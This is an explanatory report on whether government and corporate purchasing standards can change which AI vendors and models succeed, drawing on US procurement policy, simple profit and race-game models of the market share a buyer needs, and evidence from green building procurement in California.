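# Can large buyers' purchasing standards change which AI vendors and models succeed?

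## What a purchasing standard can select for

A purchasing standard is a condition that a buyer sets on what it buys or whom it buys from. Governments and large companies set such conditions on most of their purchases, and now on AI systems too. Most examples so far concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A buyer may ask how the developer trained and tested a model, or demand notice when the vendor changes it. The vendor is the company selling the system, which may be the developer or a reseller.

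A purchasing standard directly affects the buyer's own purchases. Many people who write standards also hope that vendors will change what they sell to everyone, or that vendors that already behave well will take market share from those that do not.

### Three forms of standard

An eligibility rule is the bluntest form of purchasing standard, because a vendor that fails it cannot sell to the buyer. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct how federal agencies buy and use AI, issued one in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires an agency buying an LLM to ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data (a "card"), resources for users, and a channel for complaints about outputs. Agencies should also label the relevant requirements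 "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure.

A vendor can do badly on a scored criterion and still win, because it can make up the points on another, such as price. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes the scoring process in American cities, which invite proposals and have staff score them and pick a winner. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) suggests criteria that include open-source licences, transparent pricing and thorough documentation of how the developer built and tested its tools. The effect of a criterion depends largely on its weight, and one worth five points in a hundred will decide only close contests.

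A contract term binds the vendor after it has won the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, has had such a term in effect since October 2026 for LLMs that process government data, clause GSAR 552.239-7001 (the GSA AI clause). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. Any vendor can sign such a term, and its compliance is tested later, when it has to send a notice it would rather not send.

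OMB notes that agencies that require disclosures from vendors may also use them to compare offers, as long as the solicitation (the document that invites offers) lists the relevant factors.

### Firms, versions and dispositions

A purchasing standard can select among AI vendors and models only if they differ, buyers pay for some of those differences, and the vendors they favor grow or are copied by rivals. What grows or spreads depends on what the standard applies to.

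A purchasing standard may apply to a whole firm rather than to a particular model. In February 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Neither decision was based on the quality of a particular Claude model.

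A standard may instead apply to one version of a product. Under OMB's April 2025 memorandum, an AI system that runs as an information system for an agency needs an official's authorization before deployment. The authorization covers only that system, so a vendor could make a separate version to satisfy one buyer and leave its main product unchanged.

The most ambitious target is a behavioural disposition, a tendency that a model shows across many situations. Examples include honesty and cooperation with other agents, such as whether a company's purchasing agent keeps its agreements with a supplier's agent. OMB's December memorandum addresses honesty through a "truth-seeking" principle, which requires LLMs to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It contains nothing comparable on cooperation between agents.

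Many products run on one developer's model, so a developer that makes its model more honest changes the products of every company that builds on it. A reseller can also add a filter or standing instructions that make one product behave well without changing the underlying model. A buyer can check documents and prices on paper, but to learn about a model's dispositions, such as honesty, it has to test the model in situations that resemble the ones it cares about.

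### Moving sales or changing products

Suppose two vendors, A and B, have each sold 50 of the 100 licences in a small market. A's model indicates when it doesn't have an answer, while B's makes one up. One buyer, which holds 20 of B's licences, announces that it will accept only models that indicate when they don't have an answer.

If the buyer moves its 20 licences to A, the honest model goes from 50 licences to 70, although neither vendor has changed anything. This is selection between vendors, in which the market changes because some vendors gain sales and others lose them. If B instead retrains its model for all its customers, all 100 licences are for an honest model and no sales have moved. This is adaptation within vendors, in which existing vendors change the market by changing their products or conduct.

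B has a cheaper option. It can build a separate version for the 20 licences and keep selling the bluffing model to everyone else. The split is again 70 licences for honest models and 30 for bluffing ones, as if the buyer had switched to A, but A has gained no sales and B's main product still bluffs. A rising share of compliant sales alone is therefore not enough to tell which process is at work. Someone also has to check who made each sale and whether the product differed from the one other customers got.

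Selection leaves A with more revenue to spend on its next model. Adaptation lasts only as long as B finds the requirement worth meeting, unless reversing the change would cost more than keeping it. Advocates of purchasing standards mostly seem to have adaptation in mind. For example, Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) bases its case on defence buyers' ability to influence how a capability is designed.

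### How the US government buys AI

OMB sets policy for other agencies' purchases through memoranda that specify what to include in solicitations and contracts. Each agency then rewrites its procedures to match, and contracting officers write the terms into individual purchases. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures for the December 2025 memorandum. That memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable.

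GSA negotiates master agreements with vendors, and other agencies order from them. The ordering agencies inherit GSA's terms and have little authority to modify them, according to Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). A clause in the master agreement therefore applies to many purchases at once. GSA planned to add its AI clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide contract of this kind, in November 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

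Standards can also apply further down the supply chain. A flowdown is a contract term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, and the GSA AI clause has one for subcontractors that handle government data. A model developer with no government contract can therefore come under the clause by supplying a company that has one. Agencies have a harder time getting information through the supply chain. OMB concedes that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn about a model depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

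But the government often does not dictate the terms when it buys AI. Tillipman writes that the most common route treats AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 limits the government's ability to demand more than is customary in the market, so the vendor's standard terms are the starting point. Many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to software they already license, and would have to reopen the whole deal to change the AI terms. Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies much more room to negotiate, but it is slow and they tend to avoid it for AI. The Defense Department has also used "other transactions", agreements outside the FAR in which the parties settle the terms themselves. In 2025 it used them for awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million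 each.

The GSA AI clause departs from the commercial default. Wiley Rein notes that, where the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service.

No central office like OMB sets purchasing rules for a private company such as a bank or hospital group. The company can choose its own criteria, keep them private, skip open competition and leave at renewal. Like the government, it usually starts from the vendor's standard terms, but it lacks the government's special powers, such as ending a contract for convenience or ordering changes to it unilaterally. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the blogger Zava (2026) suggests copying the structure of GSA's clause into private contracts but warns buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A company's standard applies only to its own purchases unless other companies adopt it or its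 suppliers pass it on.

### The case for purchasing as a lever

The argument usually begins with the size of the budget. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a report for the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, puts federal contracts for services that rely on AI at over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, starts from the nearly $700 billion that the federal government spends each year on all goods and services. Polsky and Doty say this spending gives the government "tremendous influence over suppliers".

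The $2 billion in AI contracts was only about 0.3% of federal purchasing. An AI vendor cares about the government's share of its own sales, which federal spending on roads and aircraft does not increase. The $2 billion figure is also from fiscal 2022, which ended before ChatGPT was released, and the market has changed greatly since then.

Polsky and Doty have a better argument, which concerns the cost of variety. Technology companies, they write, do not want to build one AI system for California and a substantially different one for New York or Texas. If that is right, even a modest buyer can change the product that everyone gets, and buyers who agree on a common standard can do it more easily. Their example is the GovAI Coalition, led by the city of San José, in which more than 150 local, county and state agencies share a standard fact sheet for vendors to fill in and a standard set of contract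 clauses. (One of the two authors worked for San José on AI.)

The argument's weak point is its premise, stated without evidence, that firms "cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions". Software is easier to vary than most goods. OMB's December memorandum lists customizable system instructions among the controls that agencies may ask vendors about, and these instructions exist so that one customer's copy can behave differently from another's.

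Some evidence suggests that one buyer's decision can affect a vendor's other customers. The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract requirements can become "de facto rules" well outside the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). After the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, at least 100 customers, from pharmaceutical to financial technology companies, asked to pause or cancel their contracts. That figure comes from Anthropic's lawyer, who had reason to emphasize the damage in court, and the requests may not all have led to lost sales. A designation that bars military contractors from using a product in their work for the department is also much harsher than a documentation rule.

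A buyer can set off a spillover without controlling its direction, and the customers in this case did not all move the same way. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation, and the user boycott that followed helped push Claude to first place in the App Store (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

The main doubt is whether a buyer is large enough to influence vendors, since a vendor with little federal revenue, for example, can decline to bid on government contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, recommends writing audit requirements into government purchasing as a possible middle way between industry-wide mandates and doing nothing. It also acknowledges that some of those companies do not sell to government agencies, and that nobody knows how far insurers, investors and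 enterprise customers would fill the gap in demand.

Tillipman objects that contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and that a contractor's remedy for a breach tends to arrive months or years after the conduct. Both problems would hold for a buyer of any size. She is writing about limits on the government's own use of AI, where the contract restrains the buyer, but her point about who is bound also applies to a standard that restrains vendors.

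### Conditions for changing the market

Whether a given standard can change more than the buyer's own purchases depends on four conditions.

A purchasing standard must distinguish between vendors to affect which ones succeed. A requirement that every vendor already meets won't shift sales or prompt changes, and if no vendor can meet it, the buyer has to waive it or go without. OMB's list of minimum documents may be close to a requirement that every vendor already meets, at least among the large developers, most of which already publish use policies and model cards.

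A vendor will pay to comply with a purchasing standard only if the sales that depend on it are worth more than the cost of compliance. The threshold share is the smallest share of the market that a buyer can hold and still make compliance profitable for the vendor. It rises with the cost of the requirement.

A purchasing standard can change the market only if vendors can't limit compliance to one buyer, or if doing so costs them more than changing their main product. A cheap separate version keeps the standard from moving sales to another vendor or changing the model that other customers get. In the example, Vendor B kept its 20 licences, so Vendor A gained nothing, and B's other customers got the same model as before.

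Finally, the buyer must be able to check compliance. Many requirements rest on self-attestation, a vendor's own unchecked statement that it meets them. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises OMB's December memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Checking takes skills that many agencies lack. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues list limited capacity to evaluate AI systems and their vendors among the main problems in federal buying. Buyers also need access to the system or to information about it. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that wanted to compare translation systems, but a vendor called its accuracy figure proprietary and would not share it. Under the GSA AI clause, the government may run its own automated assessments of a model, including for truthfulness and safety.

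## Calculating the market share a buyer needs

The threshold share has to be calculated because the cost of compliance depends partly on how other customers and rival vendors respond. The calculation starts with one vendor whose rivals do nothing, then adds a rival that can ignore the standard. The algebra is original to this report, but the part about rivals extends a published model.

### One vendor with three options

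Suppose a vendor earns a yearly profit P from a market, and one buyer accounts for a share g of that profit. The buyer announces that it will buy only from vendors that meet its standard. Compliance costs the vendor F a year in testing, paperwork and staff. If the vendor changes its main product to comply, other customers may like it less, perhaps because the model refuses more of their requests, and the vendor then loses a fraction k of its profit from them. The vendor can instead make a separate version for the buyer, which costs a further D a year.

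| Option | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Refuse | (1 − g)P |
| Comply everywhere | P − F − k(1 − g)P |
| Make a separate version | P − F − D |

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of whether EU rules will change AI products sold elsewhere, describes much the same choice for companies: leave the EU market, comply everywhere or sell two versions.

Complying everywhere beats refusing when the profit from the buyer, gP, is larger than F + k(1 − g)P. Dividing by P and collecting the terms in g gives:

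g > (F/P + k) / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the threshold share if the vendor can't make a separate version. For a vendor with P = $1 billion and F = $20 million, the buyer needs a share of 3.9% if compliance costs the vendor 2% of its profit from other customers (k = 2%), and 18.3% if it costs 20%. F is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the profit lost on other customers. Doubling F to $40 million at k = 2% would raise the threshold only to 5.9%.

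A vendor does better by offering a separate version than by refusing when g is above (F + D)/P. If D is $30 million, this threshold is 5%, regardless of what other customers think of the requirement.

A buyer with a 10% share clears both the 3.9% and the 5% thresholds, so the vendor will not refuse. What it does instead depends on k:

| Option, with g = 10% | Profit if k = 2% | Profit if k = 20% |
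|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $900 million | $900 million |
| Comply everywhere | $962 million | $800 million |
| Make a separate version | $950 million | $950 million |

At k = 2%, the vendor changes its main product, because annoying its other customers would cost $18 million and making a separate version would cost $30 million. At k = 20%, annoying them would cost $180 million, so the vendor makes the separate version. The buyer gets a compliant product either way and may not be able to tell which option the vendor chose.

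The 18.3% threshold is therefore misleading for a vendor that can make a separate version. If that version costs $30 million and k is 20%, the vendor would change its main product only if the buyer accounted for more than 85% of its profit. Above that share, losing 20% of the profit from its other customers would cost the vendor less than making the separate version.

For software, D may be much smaller than $30 million. If a filter or a set of standing instructions satisfies the buyer and costs $2 million a year, the vendor makes a separate version even at k = 2%. A buyer with a market share as small as 2.2% can then get what it asked for, but the product doesn't change for anyone else. A buyer that wants to change the main product should look for requirements that are expensive to confine to one customer, such as conditions on how the developer trains its base model.

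Some requirements have such a high k that a separate version is likely even when it is expensive. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* discusses the possibility of EU disclosure rules forcing Google to release its search model in full. Website owners could then use the model to push their pages up the rankings, so Google might have to run different algorithms inside and outside the EU.

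### Estimating the inputs

P should exclude any cost the vendor pays whichever option it takes, such as a completed training run, because those costs cancel out in the comparison. A developer that loses money overall can therefore still have a positive P, as long as its revenue from sales exceeds the cost of serving customers.

The buyer's share g is the share of one vendor's profit that comes from the buyer, which can be quite different from the buyer's share of the market. A buyer with 5% of the market that gets everything from a vendor with 25% of the market makes up 20% of that vendor's sales, but it may make up less of the profit if it negotiated a discount. For a vendor that doesn't yet supply the buyer, g is the share of its profit that it could expect from the buyer if it complied with the buyer's standard.

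F is an annual figure, so one-off costs must be spread over the years in which they are useful. Published estimates usually express compliance costs as a share of development spending, so they can't be used directly in the formula. For the draft EU AI Act of 2021, the European Commission's impact assessment estimated the added cost at 6–10% of investment in a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned gave estimates of up to 17%. The Commission called its own figure a theoretical maximum because it assumed that developers weren't already doing any of what the law would require. A vendor that already does half of what a standard requires has a lower F than one that does none of it, and so a lower threshold.

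The formula also assumes that a vendor keeps the buyer if it complies, but a compliant vendor may still lose to a competitor. If complying raises its chance of winning the buyer's business by w, the threshold for changing the main product becomes (F/P + k)/(w + k). With k = 2%, an eligibility rule that raises the vendor's chance from zero to 50% requires a buyer with a 7.7% market share. A scored criterion that adds ten percentage points requires a buyer with a 33% share. Few buyers are that large, so a lightly weighted criterion will mostly reward vendors that already comply.

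The hardest input to estimate is k. Vendors have better information about it than buyers do, and a reason to exaggerate it.

### When other customers want the same thing

The loss k is negative if other customers also want the feature, because changing the main product then brings in more profit from them. At k = −1%, the threshold in the example falls to about 1%. A separate version makes no commercial sense in this case, since the vendor would spend D and forgo the extra profit from other customers.

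Below k = −2%, the extra profit from other customers covers the $20 million, and the vendor should comply without being asked. A buyer's standard then changes nothing unless the vendor has misjudged its customers. So when other customers welcome an improvement, a small buyer can change a profit-maximizing vendor's decision only if k is within a narrow range, here between −2% and zero.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers some theoretical support for a negative k among business customers. It models a single LLM provider that sells to several competing companies. Accidents such as toxic replies or unqualified advice cost those companies money, so they will pay more for a safer model. But each company negotiates its fee separately, and the provider captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. It may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize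 the industry's total profit. A shared purchasing standard might increase that investment, although Tsoy does not test one. He finds that mandatory minimum safety levels never reduce total safety investment, but that an overly strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors that hurt the company using the LLM, not catastrophic risks. It also has only one provider, so it can't show customers moving to a safer vendor. When the harm falls on outsiders, other customers have less reason to pay for safety, and k is more likely to be positive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

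### Adding a rival

Modelling that competitive risk requires at least two vendors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race in which developers can cut corners on safety to move faster. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reduces each round of the race to three quantities, b, c and s. The market yields a benefit b, which two developers share in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1.

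Let b be 100, c be 5 and s be 1.5. If both developers are safe, each gets 50 and pays 5 for safety, leaving 45. If both are unsafe, each keeps the full 50. If only one is safe, it gets 40, or 35 after the cost, and its unsafe rival gets 60. Each developer therefore earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both also earn more when they both cut corners than when they are both safe, so they have no commercial reason to agree on safety as long as the damage falls on other people.

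Now suppose a buyer with 20% of the market decides to buy only from safe vendors. The vendors compete for the other 80% as before. If only one vendor is safe, it gets the buyer's 20 and 32 of the remaining 80, minus its cost of 5, for a total of 47. Its unsafe rival gets the other 48. If both vendors are unsafe, the result depends on whether the buyer goes without or buys anyway.

| One vendor's conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe | Row sum |
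|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 45 | 47 | 92 |
| Unsafe, and the buyer would go without | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| Unsafe, and the buyer would buy anyway | 48 | 50 | 98 |

Comparing the row sums shows whether safe conduct is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Han and colleagues apply this test to a large population of developers that copy whoever earns more. If the safe row has the higher sum, one safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. In the example, safe conduct is risk-dominant if the buyer would go without (92 against 88), but not if it would buy anyway (92 against 98).

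For any values, a buyer that would go without makes safe conduct risk-dominant when:

1.5g − (1 − g)(s − 1)/(s + 1) > 2c/b

The 1.5g is the effect of the buyer's money, since a lone safe vendor gains all of g and two unsafe vendors each lose half of it. The next term is the advantage of speed in the part of the market the buyer doesn't control. The cost c counts twice because a safe vendor pays it whether its rival is safe or unsafe. If the buyer would still buy when both vendors are unsafe, they lose nothing, and 1.5g becomes g.

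With a safety cost of 5% of the market's benefit, the thresholds are:

| Speed of an unsafe vendor | Buyer would go without | Buyer would buy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1.5 | 18% | 25% |
| s = 3 | 30% | 40% |

The results are sensitive to the cost of safety. Han and colleagues set c at 1 and b at 4 in their own simulations, which makes that cost a quarter of the market's benefit. At s = 1.5, those values would raise the thresholds to about 41% and 58%. Nobody has measured c or b for real AI vendors, so the percentages are best used to compare standards.

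These shares are well above the 3.9% in the single-vendor example, partly because safety costs more here. It costs 5% of the market, which is 10% of sales for a vendor with half the market, compared with 2% for the vendor with the $20 million bill. The race also suggests that k may be large, because a safe vendor loses other sales to an unsafe rival. At s = 1.5, its share of the open market falls from 50% to 40%, so it loses a fifth of those sales. At s = 3, it loses half.

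### Why willingness to go without matters

Two unsafe vendors can ignore a buyer's standard without losing a sale if the buyer always gives in. If the buyer really will go without, both lose sales until one complies and gets all of the buyer's business.

That threat has a limit that the row sums don't show. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008), a review of the mathematics behind such models, defines risk dominance for games where everyone playing safe and everyone playing unsafe are both stable. It treats coexistence, where each strategy does better when it is rare, as a separate case. The 20% buyer that goes without produces coexistence. A vendor does better by being safe if its rival is unsafe (47 versus 40) and by being unsafe if its rival is safe (48 versus 45), so one vendor serves the buyer and the other sells to the rest of the market.

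This split lasts from a share of about 14% to 25% at s = 1.5, and from 24% to 40% at s = 3. In a large population of vendors that copy successful ones, safe vendors become the majority at the 18% and 30% thresholds. With a 20% buyer at s = 1.5, the population settles at 70% safe. Making every vendor safe takes a share of 25% at s = 1.5 or 40% at s = 3, the same as for a buyer that gives in.

Being willing to go without a product therefore helps a buyer only in getting its first compliant vendor. Once that vendor complies, the buyer has a supplier, so the remaining vendor's decision no longer depends on whether the buyer would go without. A government that mainly wants a safe product for itself needs a 14% market share, while one that wants to change the whole market needs 25%.

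Vendors also have to believe that the buyer will enforce its standard. A vendor that expects a waiver will treat the buyer as one that would buy anyway, even if the solicitation makes the standard mandatory. An agency that already depends on a product, or has a deadline to deploy one, will find it hard to convince vendors that it will refuse waivers.

### What the race calculation leaves out

The calculation drops several parts of the original race model, and some of them matter a great deal.

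One is the risk of a disaster that wipes out an unsafe developer's earnings, which Han and colleagues include in their full model. Adding a 10% chance of this to the example with s = 1.5 lowers the threshold from 18% to 12% if the buyer would go without, and from 25% to 17% if it would buy anyway. Liability or insurance could have a similar effect, since they also make unsafe conduct expensive for the vendor. A disaster that hurts only the public would not change the thresholds.

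A winner's prize, by contrast, greatly reduces a buyer's influence. The full model gives a large reward to whoever finishes the race first, on top of the ordinary benefit in each round. In one of Han and colleagues' standard settings, the prize is worth 100 per round of the race, while ordinary sales are worth 4. With those values and no buyer, safe conduct is risk-dominant only if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. If a buyer reserved *all* ordinary sales for safe vendors, that threshold would fall only to about 76%. A purchasing standard will therefore have little effect on a developer that cares mainly about reaching some decisive capability first, unless the buyer also controls part of the prize.

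When there are many vendors, a small buyer can more easily get a compliant supplier but has a harder time changing the market. Suppose ten equal vendors share a market worth 100, and a buyer with 5% of it buys only from safe vendors. At s = 1.5, the first vendor to become safe gets the buyer's 5 plus about 6.6 from the rest of the market, compared with 10 if all ten stay unsafe and the buyer drops its requirement. Becoming safe is therefore profitable if it costs less than about 1.6. But if all ten were safe, any one of them could raise its income from 10 to about 13.6 by becoming unsafe. The likely result is that one vendor specializes in supplying the buyer while the rest of the market stays the same.

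Market shares also change over time. If other customers double their spending while the buyer's stays flat, a 20% share becomes 11%. In the example with two vendors, 11% is just too little to attract even the first vendor, although the fixed cost of safety is smaller relative to the bigger market. AI revenue has grown quickly enough to make this a practical problem, and the later section on the US government's share gives real figures.

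The race calculation also treats each vendor as wholly safe or wholly unsafe, with no separate versions of its product. If a vendor could sell the buyer a safe edition and run the rest of its business at full speed, it would win the reserved sales and keep its speed advantage. The thresholds would then no longer apply to its main product.

Finally, "safe" and "unsafe" in the model mean careful and fast development, and fast development is sometimes better for society. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the same payoffs to show that punishing every fast developer reduces welfare when the risk is low. Letting developers choose whether to commit to safety, and punishing only those that break their commitment, works better. A purchasing standard has some of this flexibility, since a vendor can decline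 to sell to the buyer without further penalty. But commitments in the paper's model take effect only if the rival commits too, whereas a vendor that signs a contract is bound even if its rivals ignore the standard.

### How people behave in the race

In the models, developers compare payoffs and copy whatever earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 online participants play a race with the same payoffs as Han and colleagues' simulations (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5). Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. The player who had progressed further at the end won a prize worth far more than any single round. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

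The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponent's moves did. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would make an unsafe choice in the next round.

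The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but in the full statistical models the effect of race position was significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Both findings come from exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not vary the amount of competition, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, and they did not answer to boards, customers or regulators.

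If vendors do match their rivals' conduct, the order of events matters, and the threshold formulas don't account for it. A buyer that acts before any vendor cuts corners might keep vendors careful, even if it would be too small to make them careful again later. Persuading one vendor to be careful might also make the other more careful, even where the payoffs favour a split in which only one of them is. A reserved share of the market could be especially useful to a vendor that is falling behind, since it offers a way to recover without cutting corners. Nobody has tested these possibilities in a game that includes a buyer.

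### Buyers who rely on a regulator

Many buyers can't judge safety themselves and would prefer to buy whatever a competent regulator has approved. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with three groups. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to follow safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce those rules or cut corners. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI.

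In the basic version, a regulator gets that funding whether or not it enforces anything. Because enforcement costs money, the regulator stops enforcing, and developers stop complying. Heavier punishments for developers don't help, because nobody imposes them. But if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, a lax regulator loses its funding. In simulations with cheap enforcement, the three groups then settle on effective regulation, safe development and wide adoption.

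The mechanism resembles the buyer that goes without, except that the refusal puts pressure on the regulator first and the developer second. It fails when enforcement is too expensive. In the simulations, funding was worth 4 to the regulator. When enforcement cost 0.5, discerning users were enough to sustain safe development. When it cost 5, a regulator that enforced the rules lost money even if everyone adopted AI, and discerning users could not sustain safe development. Where unsafe AI was still worth using, discerning users also gave up some benefit because they adopted less of it than users who ignored the regulator's reputation.

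Alalawi and colleagues do not say how many discerning users are needed. In that version of the model, everyone either follows the regulator's reputation or never adopts AI, so it leaves out the many indifferent customers real vendors can sell to. The model also doesn't let users choose between vendors, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully capture the race between AI companies. It supports the idea that conditional buying can keep a regulator honest, but it can't be used to calculate a threshold share.

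Later work from overlapping research groups examines where users would get their information. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or regulators. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users check systems themselves, at a cost, and stop adopting a developer's system when they find it unsafe. Safe and widely used systems emerge in this model only if penalties for unsafe development exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

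## What green procurement shows about market share

Nobody has measured AI vendors' compliance costs well enough to calculate their threshold share. But governments have set environmental conditions on their purchases since the 1990s, a practice called green procurement, and economists have measured what followed in a few markets. Green procurement resembles requiring AI vendors to meet a safety standard because the buyer pays for a feature that largely benefits other people. Governments also hope it will change what private customers buy, which the European Union gives as one reason for its policy.

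### How a large buyer can crowd others out

When a government buys more green products, producers may not make more of them. Marron (1997) showed in *Buying Green* that the result depends on how production costs change with volume. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the government's purchases raise the price and private customers buy less. This is called crowding out, and it can also happen when a buyer's extra demand diverts supply from others. If large-scale production is much cheaper, the government's purchases can lower the price, and private customers may buy more.

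A simple supply-and-demand example shows how much government buying can displace private buying. Suppose private customers buy 100 units of a green product a year and a government starts buying 30. If each 1% rise in price leads producers to offer 0.5% more and private customers to buy 1% less, production rises by about 10 units and private purchases fall by about 20, so two-thirds of the government's purchases displace private ones. If producers instead offer 3% more for each 1% rise in price, production rises by about 22 units and private purchases fall by about 8.

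The conventional product also gets cheaper when the government stops buying it, which can attract private customers. Marron found that total production can rise or fall, and that in some circumstances a green purchasing policy increases environmental damage.

A vendor can supply an AI model to one more customer at little cost unless it is short of computing capacity. A large buyer is therefore less likely to crowd out other customers for the model itself than for the work of showing that it complies with a standard. If a government hired most of the specialists who can test a model for dangerous behaviour, a bank might have to wait for its own tests until more people had trained to do them.

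Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, describe two other ways a green standard could backfire. Some suppliers that would have gone well beyond the cutoff may aim just above it instead. Private customers may also decide that the government is already doing enough. Simcoe and Toffel found no clear example of crowding out in green procurement, although they cite evidence that the supply of green electricity responded so little to demand that subsidies went mostly into marketing.

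### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel's own study is about green building policies, which a few dozen Californian cities had adopted by 2008. Most of these policies required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), which the non-profit US Green Building Council runs. Buildings earn LEED points for measures that range from installing bike racks to cleaning up a polluted site. Simcoe and Toffel excluded cities that also imposed requirements on private buildings, then tested whether private developers in the other adopting cities registered more LEED projects even though they didn't have to.

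Simcoe and Toffel's data cover 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008, excluding the four largest, which had no suitable comparison. The cities that adopted a policy were bigger, richer, better educated and greener, so a simple comparison would have mixed the policy's effects with differences that already existed. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, which they used as a sign of green tastes. After matching, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education, votes on environmental ballot measures or solar installations.

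For each year that a city had its policy, private developers there registered about 2.1 more LEED buildings than in the matched cities. The cities' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so there were nearly four extra private buildings for each extra public one.

The private increase that Simcoe and Toffel describe as 30% was much larger relative to annual activity. They divide the yearly effect of 2.1 registrations by 7.4, the average number of registrations per city over all eight years combined. In a typical year, the matched sample had only 0.9 private registrations per city.

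The effect also crossed city borders. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that bordered an adopting city, but had no policy themselves, with 291 matched cities. Private developers in the bordering cities registered 0.15 more LEED buildings a year, or 12% when calculated the same way. The increase is small, but it helps to rule out the possibility that easier permits for green projects explain the effect, because neighbouring cities had less reason than adopting cities to offer them.

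The supply of trained professionals also grew. Architects, engineers and contractors can become LEED Accredited Professionals by passing an exam on the standard. Adopting cities gained 9.2 more of them a year than their matched cities, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Bordering cities gained 0.7 more.

The results for the adopting cities are weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow each city over time, a stricter test because it removes the effect of any permanent differences between cities, including unrecorded ones. Annual private registrations in adopting cities rose by an extra 1.1 for every year since adoption, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 2.6. The increase in accredited professionals was not statistically significant either. Both increases were significant in the bordering cities, which made up a larger sample. But professionals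 there were already gaining accreditation faster than in the matched cities before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about a coming policy may have prompted them.

A spillover from the cities' policies is still the most plausible explanation, since both kinds of test give positive estimates and the main weakness is that only 26 adopting cities could be matched. The size of the spillover is much less certain. The study measures LEED registrations, not energy savings. LEED awards points mainly for design, and the evidence that LEED buildings cost less to run is mixed, so a buyer's standard can spread through a market without bringing the full benefit the buyer wanted.

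### Why private developers followed

The cities' policies might have influenced developers partly by making people aware of LEED. If so, the effect should have been stronger in cities where more people already wanted green products. Simcoe and Toffel found no consistent sign of this, whether they measured green tastes by Prius ownership, education or votes on environmental measures.

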